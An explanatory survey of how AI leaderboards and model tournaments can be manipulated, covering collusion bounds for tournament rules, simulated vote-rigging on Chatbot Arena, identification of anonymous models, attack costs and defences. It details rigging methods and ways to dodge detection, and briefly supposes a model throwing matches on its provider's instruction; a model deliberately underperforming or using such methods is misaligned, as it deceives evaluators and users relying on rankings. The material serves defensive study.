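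In September 2026, Ding, Li and Wang proved in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* that Randomized Death Match also reaches the multiplicative limit of 3/2. The previous best rule guaranteed a weaker limit of 7/2. The random bracket has no multiplicative limit, because fixing a match can give some pairs a chance of winning when they had none.

Their proof looks at who drops out first. An entrant's chance of dropping out first is the number of opponents who beat it, divided by the number of possible pairs. Suppose A would beat B but loses on purpose. If an outsider drops out first, the same deal continues in a smaller field, where the limit already holds by induction. If A or B drops out first, their match has no effect on the rest of the tournament. But the deal gives A one more loss and B one fewer, so A is likelier to drop out first and B is less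 likely to. There are three cases:

- If A had no losses, it was certain to win and the pair can't gain.
- If A had at least two, the extra loss raises its chance of dropping out first by at most half.
- If A had exactly one, that chance doubles. But whenever the entrant that beat A drops out first, A is left unbeaten and would have won honestly. These draws make up for the doubling. If the entrant that beat A can't drop out because it is itself unbeaten, the pair has no chance with or without the deal.

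Small changes to a procedure can make it much easier to exploit. Suppose the winner of each match stays on to play the next entrant in a random order. This rule resembles Randomized Death Match, but its bound is about 1/2 or higher. An example that Schneider and colleagues use against several rules shows why. A favourite beats everyone except one weak entrant, which loses to everyone else. If the favourite has to stay on, it will meet the weak entrant whenever that entrant comes later in the order. In a knockout, another entrant usually eliminates the weak one first.

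The Copeland rule, which gives the title to the entrant with the most wins and uses some method to break ties, is the most familiar rule and does worst. Suppose 101 entrants stand in a circle and each beats the next 50, so everyone has 50 wins. Each entrant belongs to two neighbouring pairs, so the pairs' combined chances of winning the title add up to 200% across the 101 pairs, and at least one pair has a chance below 2%. If the entrant that would have won that pair's match loses on purpose, its neighbour has 51 wins and takes the title outright, which raises the pair's chance to 100%. With more entrants, the gain can get arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. This holds for any method of breaking ties, even though the rule is monotone.

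A knockout can crown an entrant even if a rival beat both that entrant and everyone it beat. Schvartzman and colleagues designed a rule, Randomized King of the Hill, that avoids this problem and still has a bound of 1/3 for pairs. If nobody is unbeaten, the rule draws an entrant at random, removes that entrant and everyone it beats, and repeats this with the rest.

### What the loser gives up

The additive bound is for partners who share everything. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, argue that most partners don't, because the winner may refuse to share the prize, the organiser may punish the loser, and a defeat may harm the loser's reputation. They therefore assume that a pair will fix a match only if its joint gain is more than λ times the chance of winning that the loser gives up.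 λ measures how selfish the partners are. When it is zero, they care only about their joint chance of winning, and as it grows they fix fewer matches.

The three-way cycle shows how selfish entrants must be before any rule that respects Condorcet winners can stop all deals between pairs. If A loses to B on purpose, B's chance rises by 1 − b and A gives up a. The deal is unattractive only if the joint gain, 1 − b − a, is at most λ × a. The same applies to the other two deals, which gives

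1 − b ≤ (λ + 1) × a

1 − c ≤ (λ + 1) × b

1 − a ≤ (λ + 1) × c

Since a, b and c add up to 1, adding the three lines gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so λ must be at least 1. This means each entrant must care at least twice as much about its own chance as about its partner's.

Pennock and colleagues used a computer to find rules that work at λ = 1 for up to six entrants, and they conjecture that such rules exist for any number. But the rules they examined from earlier papers all do badly. Under Randomized Death Match with n entrants, the favourite and the weak entrant from the example above jointly gain n − 2 times what the weak one gives up. In a random bracket with at least four entrants, the weak one gives up nothing, because it could never have won the title, so no amount of selfishness would prevent the deal.

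A rule from 2025 was the first to work at a fixed level of selfishness, λ = 11, however many entrants there are. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 2 with a rule they call BlockBonusedWinStrength. If there is an unbeaten entrant, it wins. Otherwise, the rule picks the winner by lottery, with each entrant's chances based on a score. Each extra win triples an entrant's basic score, and the entrant also gets credit for the basic scores of the entrants it beat.

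The rule then adds a bonus for blockers, which are entrants that beat someone who has no other losses. A blocker could hand its opponent the title by losing that match on purpose, so the rule makes sure the blocker has a good chance at the title itself, which it would give up by losing. The best possible value for λ is still somewhere between 1 and 2.

With eight entrants, in the example of the favourite and the weak entrant, the formulas give these chances:

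| Rule | Favourite | Weak partner | Joint gain from the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random knockout bracket | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3 points |
| Randomized Death Match | 75.0% | 3.6% | 21.4 points |
| BlockBonusedWinStrength | 44.7% | 21.7% | 33.6 points |
| Winner stays on | 48.2% | 12.5% | 39.3 points |
| Most wins, ties broken at random | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0 points |

Under BlockBonusedWinStrength, the pair gains more than twice as much as in the bracket, but the weak partner has to give up a chance of more than one in five. An independent competitor might well refuse. If the same owner entered both, the sacrifice is no loss to the owner, so only the last column matters.

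### Larger groups

Groups of more than two can gain more. Schneider and colleagues generalise the cycle to 2k − 1 entrants in a circle, each of whom beats the next k − 1. Take any entrant together with the k − 1 who beat it. If they all lose to it on purpose, it becomes unbeaten. There are 2k − 1 such groups and each entrant belongs to k of them, so their joint chances average k/(2k − 1). Some group can therefore gain at least

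1 − k/(2k − 1) = (k − 1)/(2k − 1)

That is 1/3 for pairs and 2/5 for groups of three, and it approaches 1/2 as groups grow.

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule achieves this bound for every group size. Schvartzman and colleagues disproved this by showing that, with 1,878 entrants, every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one allows some group of up to 939 to gain more than 1/2. They also found a rule that limits the gain to 2/3 for groups of any size, but it isn't monotone, so a single entrant can sometimes gain by losing.

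For groups of three, Pennock and colleagues cite a bound of 31/60 for one rule and 1/2 for a more recent one. The lower limit of 2/5 leaves some room for improvement. Groups of three or four seem most relevant to AI, since few providers would enter hundreds of models in one contest.

### Providers as coalitions

Ding and Weinberg illustrate collusion with two e-sports teams that share a sponsor, which wants either of them to win the prize. An AI provider with several entries is in the same position. It gains the publicity of first place whichever of its models wins, and it doesn't have to trust or pay a partner. Its selfishness is therefore close to zero. BlockBonusedWinStrength would be a poor defence against such a provider, and a random bracket or Randomized Death Match would be better. Rival providers would have more trouble making a deal, so BlockBonusedWinStrength could make sense if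 those deals were the main worry.

AI models play real matches against each other. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, list tournaments between AI bots among the uses of the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. Two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, met in the semi-final. o3 won that match and then the final, so OpenAI could not have done better by arranging a different result. But if o4-mini had been more likely than o3 to beat the other finalist, OpenAI would have had a reason to want o3 to lose the semi-final.

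The theorems apply quite directly to contests like this one. The model chooses its own moves, so it can lose on purpose if its provider has trained or instructed it to. It may also be able to identify its opponent by name or from the way it plays. Organisers can make match-fixing harder by hiding the entrants' names and drawing each round just before it starts. They should also avoid a group stage that feeds into a seeded knockout, because an entrant could then lose a group match to get an easier opponent, as in the badminton case.

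With one decisive game per pair, Bradley-Terry ranks entrants by total wins, which makes it a Copeland rule. A model never gains by losing under this rule, but the collusion bound is close to 1 in a large field, so the rule offers the least protection when one provider owns two of the entrants.

#### Noisy matches

The results of real matches are less certain than the theory assumes. Schneider and colleagues show that if a rule limits the gain from manipulation to 1/3 for every fixed table of results, it also limits the average gain to 1/3 when the results are random.

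Uncertainty can even help a great deal. Ding and Weinberg consider tournaments in which matches are independent and nobody wins any match with a chance above 1/2 + ε. The lowest possible collusion bound for pairs is then

ε/3 + 2ε²/3

and both the random bracket and Randomized Death Match achieve it. At ε = 1/2, where results may be certain, this is the familiar 1/3. At ε = 0 it is zero, because two partners who are evenly matched with everyone have the same prospects whichever of them advances.

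Arena's first-ranked model has a 58% win rate against its twentieth. If no model in a tournament had a larger edge than that, ε would be 0.08 and the bound would be about 3 percentage points. But this assumes that a single vote decides each match. If a majority of 101 votes decided it instead, the better model would win about 95% of the time, and the bound would rise to about 28 points. Collecting more votes per match makes the ranking more accurate, but also makes it easier to predict which result would be worth fixing.

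#### Arenas

The theory fits an arena less well. A model in a battle sees the user's prompt but not its opponent's name or answer, so it has no easy way to lose only to a particular partner, and giving bad answers all the time would help every rival. Users also decide who wins, and Schvartzman and colleagues point out that a voter has a small influence on every match, whereas a team has complete control over its own matches and none over the rest.

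Matches between two partners also make up only a small share of each model's battles on an arena. If a model has 10,000 battles spread evenly over 300 opponents, it meets each one about 33 times. Winning all 33 instead of half would add about 17 wins and raise its score by about one point, less than half the average gap between adjacent models near the top. If the two partners met 100 times, the gain would be three or four points, or about one place. One thrown game can decide a small tournament, but on an arena a provider would also need to affect battles against other companies' models.

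The theorems cover only the chance of winning the title, so a partner with no chance of winning it loses nothing by throwing a match. On a leaderboard, that partner would also drop in rank, which may hurt its provider. But a provider might use a model it no longer cares about, and positions below first are also worth fixing a match for. Ding and colleagues mention that other theorists have extended the theoretical model to several prizes. They also note that tournaments in which some pairs never meet are more common in practice and would need new definitions. An arena with about 300 models has almost 45,000 possible pairs.

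## How false votes move a model's rank

Anyone who votes on an arena, including a rival provider, can make a model lose a battle by voting for its opponent's worse answer. Researchers have simulated several ways to use such false votes. The effort each one takes depends mainly on how often the manipulator encounters a battle where a false vote helps.

### Voting for the target

The direct method is to vote for the target model whenever it appears, however bad its answer, and to skip every other battle. Each false vote raises the target's score and lowers its opponent's, but the target rarely appears. If an arena draws pairs evenly from m models, each model takes part in 2/m of the battles. That is about 1% with 190 models and 0.7% with 300, so the manipulator must submit roughly 100 to 150 prompts for each vote for the target.

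In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated the direct method on about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena. Their simulated manipulator recognised the target model 95% of the time. They counted both false votes and interactions, which are all the prompts the manipulator submits, whether or not a vote follows.

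| Move | Votes the model already had | False votes | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4th to 1st | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Each false vote takes about 65 interactions, as expected with roughly 130 models shown two at a time. The move at the bottom of the list takes few false votes because that model started with few votes, and the effect of one vote on a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of battles behind it. The same method can also lower a model's rank. In the simulation, 557 votes against the leader dropped it to second place.

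These vote counts are probably too low for a manipulator who makes mistakes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also assume that the manipulator misidentifies another model as the target 5% of the time. Over 206,000 interactions, that would produce at least 10,000 misdirected votes. The table lists only 3,127 votes, so it seems to leave the misdirected ones out.

A newly listed model is an easier target than an established one. Arena requires at least 1,000 battles before it lists a model. If a model has won half of its first 1,000, 50 added wins raise its score by about 17 points, which moves it up five or six places where neighbours are three points apart. New models may also appear in more battles than others, which gives the manipulator more chances to vote for them. However, the 95% margin of error on such a score is more than 20 points either way, so Arena's rank spread would show that the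 new position is uncertain.

### Why a vote between B and C moves A

A manipulator can also use battles in which the target doesn't appear. Suppose three models have met 100 times per pair. A and B split their battles 50–50, A beat C 54–46, and B beat C 55–45. B has 105 wins and A has 104, so B leads. Someone who wants A to come first then adds four votes for C over B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model before and after gives these scores, in Elo points relative to the average of the three:

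| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +9.3 | +9.3 |
| B | +11.6 | +6.7 |
| C | −20.9 | −15.9 |

A now leads by 2.6 points, although no vote on A has changed. Under the old strengths, B would be expected to win about 107 of its 204 battles. It actually won 105, so the new fit lowers B's score and raises C's until the expected and actual wins match. A's score doesn't change because the effects of B's fall and C's rise on A's expected wins cancel out. Two false votes would have been enough to put A ahead, by 0.2 points.

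Each vote for C over B closed the gap between A and B by about 1.2 points. A vote for A over B would have closed it by 2.3, because it also raises A's score. But with 300 models, A and B meet in only one in about 45,000 battles, while each appears in one in 150. An attacker who votes against B as well as for A therefore doubles the number of battles that can help A, and each additional rival they vote against adds about as many again.

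Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, used about 140,000 battles from a public release of July 2025 to measure how many fewer interactions a manipulator needs when also voting against rival models. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 45,800 interactions when the manipulator voted only for o3, and 22,200 when the manipulator also voted against the three models that had led the original list. The combined method offered a useful vote in about 14% of battles, compared with 3.5% when voting only for o3.

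The number of false votes nearly doubled, from 1,618 to 3,066, probably because the manipulator kept voting against the same three models throughout, and votes against the second and third no longer helped once o3 had overtaken them. To reach second place, voting against rivals reduced both the number of interactions, from 16,800 to 2,000, and the number of votes, from 564 to 243. Cho and Kim treat these figures as a comparison between methods, not as estimates of the effort needed to manipulate the live site.

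### Using every battle

A manipulator who can identify all the models doesn't have to skip any battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. For each battle, their method estimates how a vote for either model, a tie or no vote would change the gap between the target and the model one place above it, then picks the option that helps the target most.

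They tried this on six fairly weak models, which started around 92nd place on average. Over 20,000 battles, the direct method raised the targets by about four places on average and the indirect method by about ten. (Min and colleagues call all 20,000 "votes", but Huang, Nasr and colleagues would call them interactions, since the direct method skips nearly all of them.)

Min and colleagues then made the manipulator's task harder in several ways. They also compared a version of the indirect method that uses the full record of past votes with one that uses only the published scores. The gains, in places, were:

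| Condition | Direct | Indirect, past votes | Indirect, published scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the battles have unidentified models | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other users add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |

An operator might respond to suspicious votes by showing a model less often, which would stop the direct method but only weaken the indirect one (second row). Keeping the vote records private probably wouldn't help much either (last column).

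In a more realistic test, Min and colleagues used a real classifier, 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts. The indirect method raised the target model about five places when it used past votes and three when it used only published scores. The direct method raised it fewer than two places, even when every model was identified correctly. On a version of the leaderboard that corrected for answer length, the indirect method still raised the target about four places on average.

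Weak models tend to have fewer votes, so these gains don't apply directly to models at the top of the list. Fleisig and colleagues used false votes to raise some models by up to 20 places. Their method of recalculating the ranking for each vote moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places and brought eight into the top five. Their simpler method brought fifteen into the top five.

Models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, partly because they had been in more battles. The best predictor of a large gain was the number of models within 50 points above the target.

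### What a larger arena changes

Fleisig and colleagues also varied the vote set from a quarter to twice its original size. They kept the share of false votes at about a tenth, and the largest gain in rank hardly changed. The number of false votes needed for a given gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes.

In their data, fewer than 2,000 false votes out of 100,000 were enough to move many models up two or three places. Fleisig and colleagues put Arena's text leaderboard at more than five million votes, so the same 2% share there would be about 100,000 false votes. Some specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have only about 100,000 votes, so 2,000 false votes might still be enough there.

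The estimate for the text leaderboard extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose largest set had about 200,000 votes, half of them resampled from the other half. It also assumes that the target model and its rivals have their usual share of the votes. A new model with few votes would take fewer false votes to move, however many votes the other models have.

### How well anonymity holds

Researchers have repeatedly broken the anonymity of battles, without relying on models to name themselves, which Arena's filters would catch.

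Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested 22 models and identified most of them with more than 95% accuracy. The classifier from Min and colleagues picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 97% of the time. It also correctly identified the source of 328 out of 360 answers that three models had given through Chatbot Arena itself.

Cho and Kim tested their method on newer models. Given one answer from the target model and one from another, it picked the target's answer 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on prompts from the arena. It also did well at telling apart closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, a 2025 study of leaderboard security, raises the same concern about leaderboards for image generators.

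These tests are easier than a real arena because the target appears in them much more often. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models, and every pair in Cho and Kim's main test included the target. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not the target is present, and the target appears in 1% of battles. In 10,000 battles, the detector would catch 95 of the target's 100 appearances but also raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

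Fleisig and colleagues used a somewhat harder mix, in which a quarter of the answers came from the target. When their method attributed an answer to an open-weight model, the attribution was correct more than 80% of the time for nearly all the models tested. For three of OpenAI's closed models, the figure was only about 40–50%.

Still, a manipulator may not need to identify models very accurately. Cho and Kim compared seven identification methods in their simulation, all with votes against the three rivals. Bringing o3 from fifth place to first took 26,400 interactions with the least effective method, only about a fifth more than the 22,200 needed with their own. The difference was larger for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place and needed 109,100 interactions with the least effective method and 64,700 with theirs. Making answers harder to recognise would therefore increase the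 number of interactions a manipulator needs, but it might not add many for a model already near the top.

### How few honest votes a top rank can rest on

A leaderboard can also depend heavily on a few votes cast in good faith. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to check the result. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 57,477 votes already contain 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes.

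Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Surprising results like these move the scores most, as they did under online Elo. A model with a 90% chance of winning ends up 0.9 wins below expectation if it loses, compared with 0.5 for losing to an equally strong model.

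Other vote sets were sturdier:

| Vote set | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is stable because its 80 questions were carefully written and its human judges were experts. But it also covered only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 games from a set of 109,892 NBA games changed which team ranked first.

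*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also examines reversed and added votes. In the same Chatbot Arena dataset, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Both studies used approximate searches, so their removal counts, five here and two in the other study, are upper limits on the smallest number that would work.

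Much of this fragility involves leads too small to mean anything. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that it took, on average across their datasets, 13 times as many changes to put the rising model's confidence interval entirely above that of the model it replaced as it took just to change their ranks. But Huang, Shen and colleagues found arenas where removing a small share of votes made a model lose its position as sole leader even when the ranking took confidence intervals into account.

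The nine added votes are a minimum for someone with full control over the data, but an ordinary voter can't remove other people's votes or choose which models meet. The operator, however, decides which votes to leave out. If first place depends on two or three votes, a routine change to a filter could decide which model gets it, even if the operator has no favourite.

Careless voting does much less damage than a targeted campaign of the same size. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that a few random changes barely affected the overall order, while the same number of well-chosen changes clearly did.

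### Simulations and real votes

All of the vote-rigging results come from simulations in which researchers added false votes to copies of past data. They avoided casting false votes on the live site because that would have corrupted a ranking people use. The simulations show how the ranking would respond if Arena counted the false votes, but not how many Arena would filter out first.

None of these studies identifies a confirmed case of vote fraud on Arena. According to a note in the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a few hundred false votes from many accounts could look like ordinary disagreement and change a model's score by less than the margin of error.

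An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated the arena's votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the result. The operators replied that their filters can discard votes without the voter noticing. The claim remains unconfirmed.

According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a market on the betting site Polymarket will pay out based on which company leads Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat, but the incentive it describes is clear. Someone who bets on the leader can profit from false votes without any connection to a provider, and the model only has to stay ahead until the market settles.

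Something similar may already have happened with music. In June 2026, a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already paid out on first place. There is no public proof that anyone bought the streams to win a bet.

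## Detecting false votes and raising their price

An operator can defend a leaderboard against false votes by detecting and discarding them, or by making each one so expensive that manipulation is no longer worthwhile. Detection also makes manipulation more expensive, because a manipulator who risks being caught has to spread the votes over more accounts.

### What an attack costs

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up a manipulator's costs as follows:

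total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the detector

An action is a prompt or a vote, and the detector is the software that recognises the target model's answers. The number of accounts the manipulator needs is the number of actions divided by the most actions one account can make before the operator blocks it, rounded up. When the operator gets better at detecting manipulation, that maximum falls and the manipulator needs more accounts.

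Without any defences, the manipulator needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the only real expense is the detector. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that expense at $440 at most. They trained their detector on 200 prompts, with 50 answers per model for each prompt. At the prices they used, 50 answers cost about 13 cents from a proprietary model and 5 cents from an open one, which comes to $2.20 per prompt for ten proprietary and twenty open models.

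In the simulation, moving a model from fifth place to fourth took 322 false votes and 18,000 interactions. Moving it to first took 206,000 interactions. The table applies the formula to both cases. For illustration, it uses prices of $1 per account and 0.2 cents for a commercial service to solve each CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs.

| Defence | Fifth to fourth | Fifth to first |
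| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $440 | $440 |
| CAPTCHA for every action | $476 | $852 |
| Login, 100 actions per account | $620 | $2,500 |
| Login, 20 actions per account | $1,340 | $10,740 |
| New prompt and new detector for every action | $39,600 | $453,200 |

A provider could easily afford any of the first four rows. The last row looks much better for the operator, but only if the manipulator has to train a separate detector for each prompt. Min and colleagues built a classifier that also worked on prompts it was not trained on. A provider promoting its own model may not need a classifier. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that it could log every answer its model gives and look for the arena's answers in the log.

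A limit on each account's actions is more effective if the operator counts prompts and not only votes. With a limit of 20 per account, an attacker needs 900 accounts for 18,000 interactions but only 17 for 322 votes, so a limit on votes alone does little against someone who skips most battles. Likewise, if the operator checked for repeated prompts only in battles that ended in a vote, the attacker would need only 322 new prompts, which would cost about $700.

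A strict limit would bother few honest users. The voting records behind the simulation contain 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each, so fewer than one user in five can have cast 20 or more. Logging in is also little trouble for honest users, since most already have an email or social media account. But some people may ask different questions or stay away once they are no longer anonymous.

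Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that hardly any defence could stop a manipulator with enough money to hire real people to vote. At one prompt a minute and $10 an hour, 18,000 interactions would cost $3,000 in wages, plus the cost of recruiting enough people. Once fake accounts cost more than that, hiring people would be cheaper, so stricter account checks would not raise the price of manipulation any further.

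### Testing for suspicious voters

To catch manipulators earlier, the operator can look for users who vote differently from everyone else. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the user votes like an ordinary user, and past votes show how likely each choice would then be. If p₁ is the chance that an ordinary user would have cast the first vote, p₂ the second and so on, the test statistic is

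T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The less probable a vote is, the more it adds to T. To test a user, the operator simulates many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes, and flags that user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high as theirs.

Suppose ordinary users choose the stronger model in 70% of battles. Each vote for the stronger model then adds 0.71 to T, and each vote for the weaker one adds 2.41. A typical user with ten votes chooses the weaker model three times and has a T of 12.2. A user who chose it eight times would have a T of 20.7. Only 0.16% of ordinary users would score that high, so the test would flag this user. Seven votes for the weaker model would not quite be enough, because 1.06% of ordinary users cast at least seven.

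Now consider a manipulator who flips a coin in every battle without the target. Ignoring the few battles in which the target appears, the chance of catching this person depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts:

| Votes cast | Caught, at most 1% false alarms | Caught, at most 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 25% | 59% |
| 50 | 66% | 90% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

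The looser threshold catches the manipulator much sooner, but it could flag almost 24,000 of 477,322 honest users. Even the 1% threshold could flag nearly 4,800. If that test also caught all 180 accounts of a manipulator who used each for 100 actions, those accounts would make up fewer than one in 25 of the flagged users. The operator could still discard every flagged user's votes, since losing 1% of honest users hardly affects the ranking's precision. However, the honest users lost would be those with the most unusual tastes, so the ranking would shift slightly towards majority opinion.

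The 70% in this example is also optimistic. The rate for Arena's first model against its twentieth is 58%, and at that rate it would take about 600 votes to catch 95% of coin-flippers at the 1% threshold. Users cast 3.5 votes on average, so a typical account has far too few votes for this test.

A manipulator can weaken detection further by mixing in ordinary votes, using the public leaderboard to work out how people tend to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published scores, so that a manipulator who imitates the published ranking also copies its errors. The operator then checks whether a user's votes fit the altered scores better than the true ones. More noise makes imitators easier to catch but puts more models in the wrong order. Near the top, where scores are close, even a little noise would change the order. The operator would also have to keep the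 full voting records secret, because anyone who had them could compute the true scores.

### Defences in simulation

Min and colleagues tried several defences against their own simulated attacks. One targeted the direct method, which leads attackers to make the same passive choice in many consecutive battles. After a user made a long run of identical choices, the defence discarded that user's next 200 votes. This removed about 80% of the attack's gain even when the run had to last 100 battles. It does nothing against manipulators who vary their choices.

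They also ran the likelihood test, which detected coin-flippers and the indirect method that uses past votes, but the version that uses only published scores was hard to detect. When the manipulator also cast some ordinary votes, this reduced detection much more than it weakened the attack.

Their last defence examines votes instead of users, so having many accounts doesn't help the manipulator. It estimates from past scores how likely each model was to win and discards the vote if a strong enough favourite lost. After 20,000 battles, the target had still gained this many places:

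| Discard the vote if the loser's expected win rate was above | Direct | Indirect, past votes | Indirect, published scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

At the strictest setting, the filter removes less than half of the gain from either indirect method, and it also discards honest votes. If voters prefer one model to another by 75 to 25, the filter discards all 25 votes for the weaker model, which exaggerates the gap and makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

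The filter has no effect on votes between models near the top of the leaderboard, because an expected win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of 147 points, far more than the gap between first and twentieth place. It is better suited to catching rare, very surprising votes, and would probably have discarded the two votes that decided first place in one Chatbot Arena dataset.

### Voting rules that ignore extra identities

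Per-user tests and limits become weaker when one person can have many accounts. A false-name-proof voting rule, under which nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other identities, would solve this problem. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, even with two candidates. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of one voter who prefers A and two who prefer B. A's supporter can create two more identities and win by three votes to two.

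A false-name-proof rule can do little, as the following argument shows. Let P(a, b) be A's chance of winning when A has a votes and B has b.

- Someone who has already voted for A must not gain by voting for A again. Once A has at least one vote, another one can't raise P.
- Voting for A must not hurt A either, or its supporters would do better to stay away. Another vote therefore can't lower P.
- After the first vote for A, further votes for A make no difference, and the same goes for B. So P(100, 1) = P(1, 1).
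- If the rule treats the candidates alike, P(1, 1) is 1/2.

A candidate with 100 votes against one therefore wins only half the time. The votes can decide the result only if they are unanimous.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) shows, for any number of candidates, what a rule can do if it treats all candidates alike, never penalises voting and is false-name-proof. It can ignore the votes and pick a winner at random, or it can draw two candidates at random, elect one if every voter prefers it to the other, and flip a coin if voters disagree. It can also choose between these two methods by lottery. With 300 models and millions of votes, voters would be unanimous on hardly any pair, so each model would win about one time in 300. Drawing a random ballot and electing its first choice is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof, because casting extra ballots for a model raises its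 chance of winning.

These results allow for manipulators who submit several different ballots. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers a simpler manipulator who only repeats the same ballot, for example by refreshing a web page and voting again. Even then, no rule that avoids chance can simultaneously make repeat votes useless, never penalise voting, and treat all candidates alike.

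#### When an extra identity costs something

Vote totals can matter again if extra identities have a price. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let c be the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what victory is worth to the voter. With two candidates who both have votes, the most responsive rule gives the leader a winning chance of

1/2 + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

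An extra vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth its price. If c is 0.15, a candidate one vote ahead wins 65% of the time, and a candidate four votes ahead always wins. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%.

For a leaderboard, c would be tiny. If first place is worth $100,000 and an extra account costs $1, c is 0.00001, and a model would need a lead of 50,000 votes to be sure of winning. At $10 per account, it would still need a lead of 5,000.

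Groups make the problem worse because all of a candidate's supporters benefit from each extra vote and can share its cost. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups. If c is 0.1 and each candidate has between a third and two thirds of the support, that rule picks the less popular candidate at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. People who have bet on the same model could easily form such a group.

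In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer suggests checking only some of the voters after the vote. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, the operator asks 41 of A's voters to prove who they are. If they are 41 different people, A has more real supporters than B could have, and nobody else needs checking. Otherwise, the operator removes the voters who didn't respond and starts again with the rest. In this example, the operator checks fewer than half the voters, but close races need more checks. At 5,040 votes to 4,960, the operator would have to check 4,961 people.

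An arena therefore has to rely mainly on identity checks. Without them, a ranking rule can resist extra accounts only by almost ignoring the vote totals, which would defeat the purpose of an arena. Rate limits and likelihood tests still help, mainly by reducing how much a manipulator can do with each identity.

### What Arena does, and what outsiders can check

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated May of that year, listed these safeguards:

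- detection of malicious users;
- bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare on all traffic;
- Google's reCAPTCHA for each chat and vote;
- a daily limit on votes from each IP address;
- filters for low-quality data and for prompts that appear too often;
- a delay before new rankings come out, to allow time for manual corrections.

The daily limit applies to votes, so a manipulator who skips most battles would use it up slowly. Conitzer and Yokoo note that many people can share one IP address, which forces operators to set such limits fairly high. CAPTCHAs make it harder to create accounts automatically but don't stop someone from creating a few by hand.

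Login would address the identity problem more directly, but in May 2025 LMArena was still only planning to add it, as an option. Optional login does little against false votes unless votes from logged-in users count for more, because a manipulator can stay logged out.

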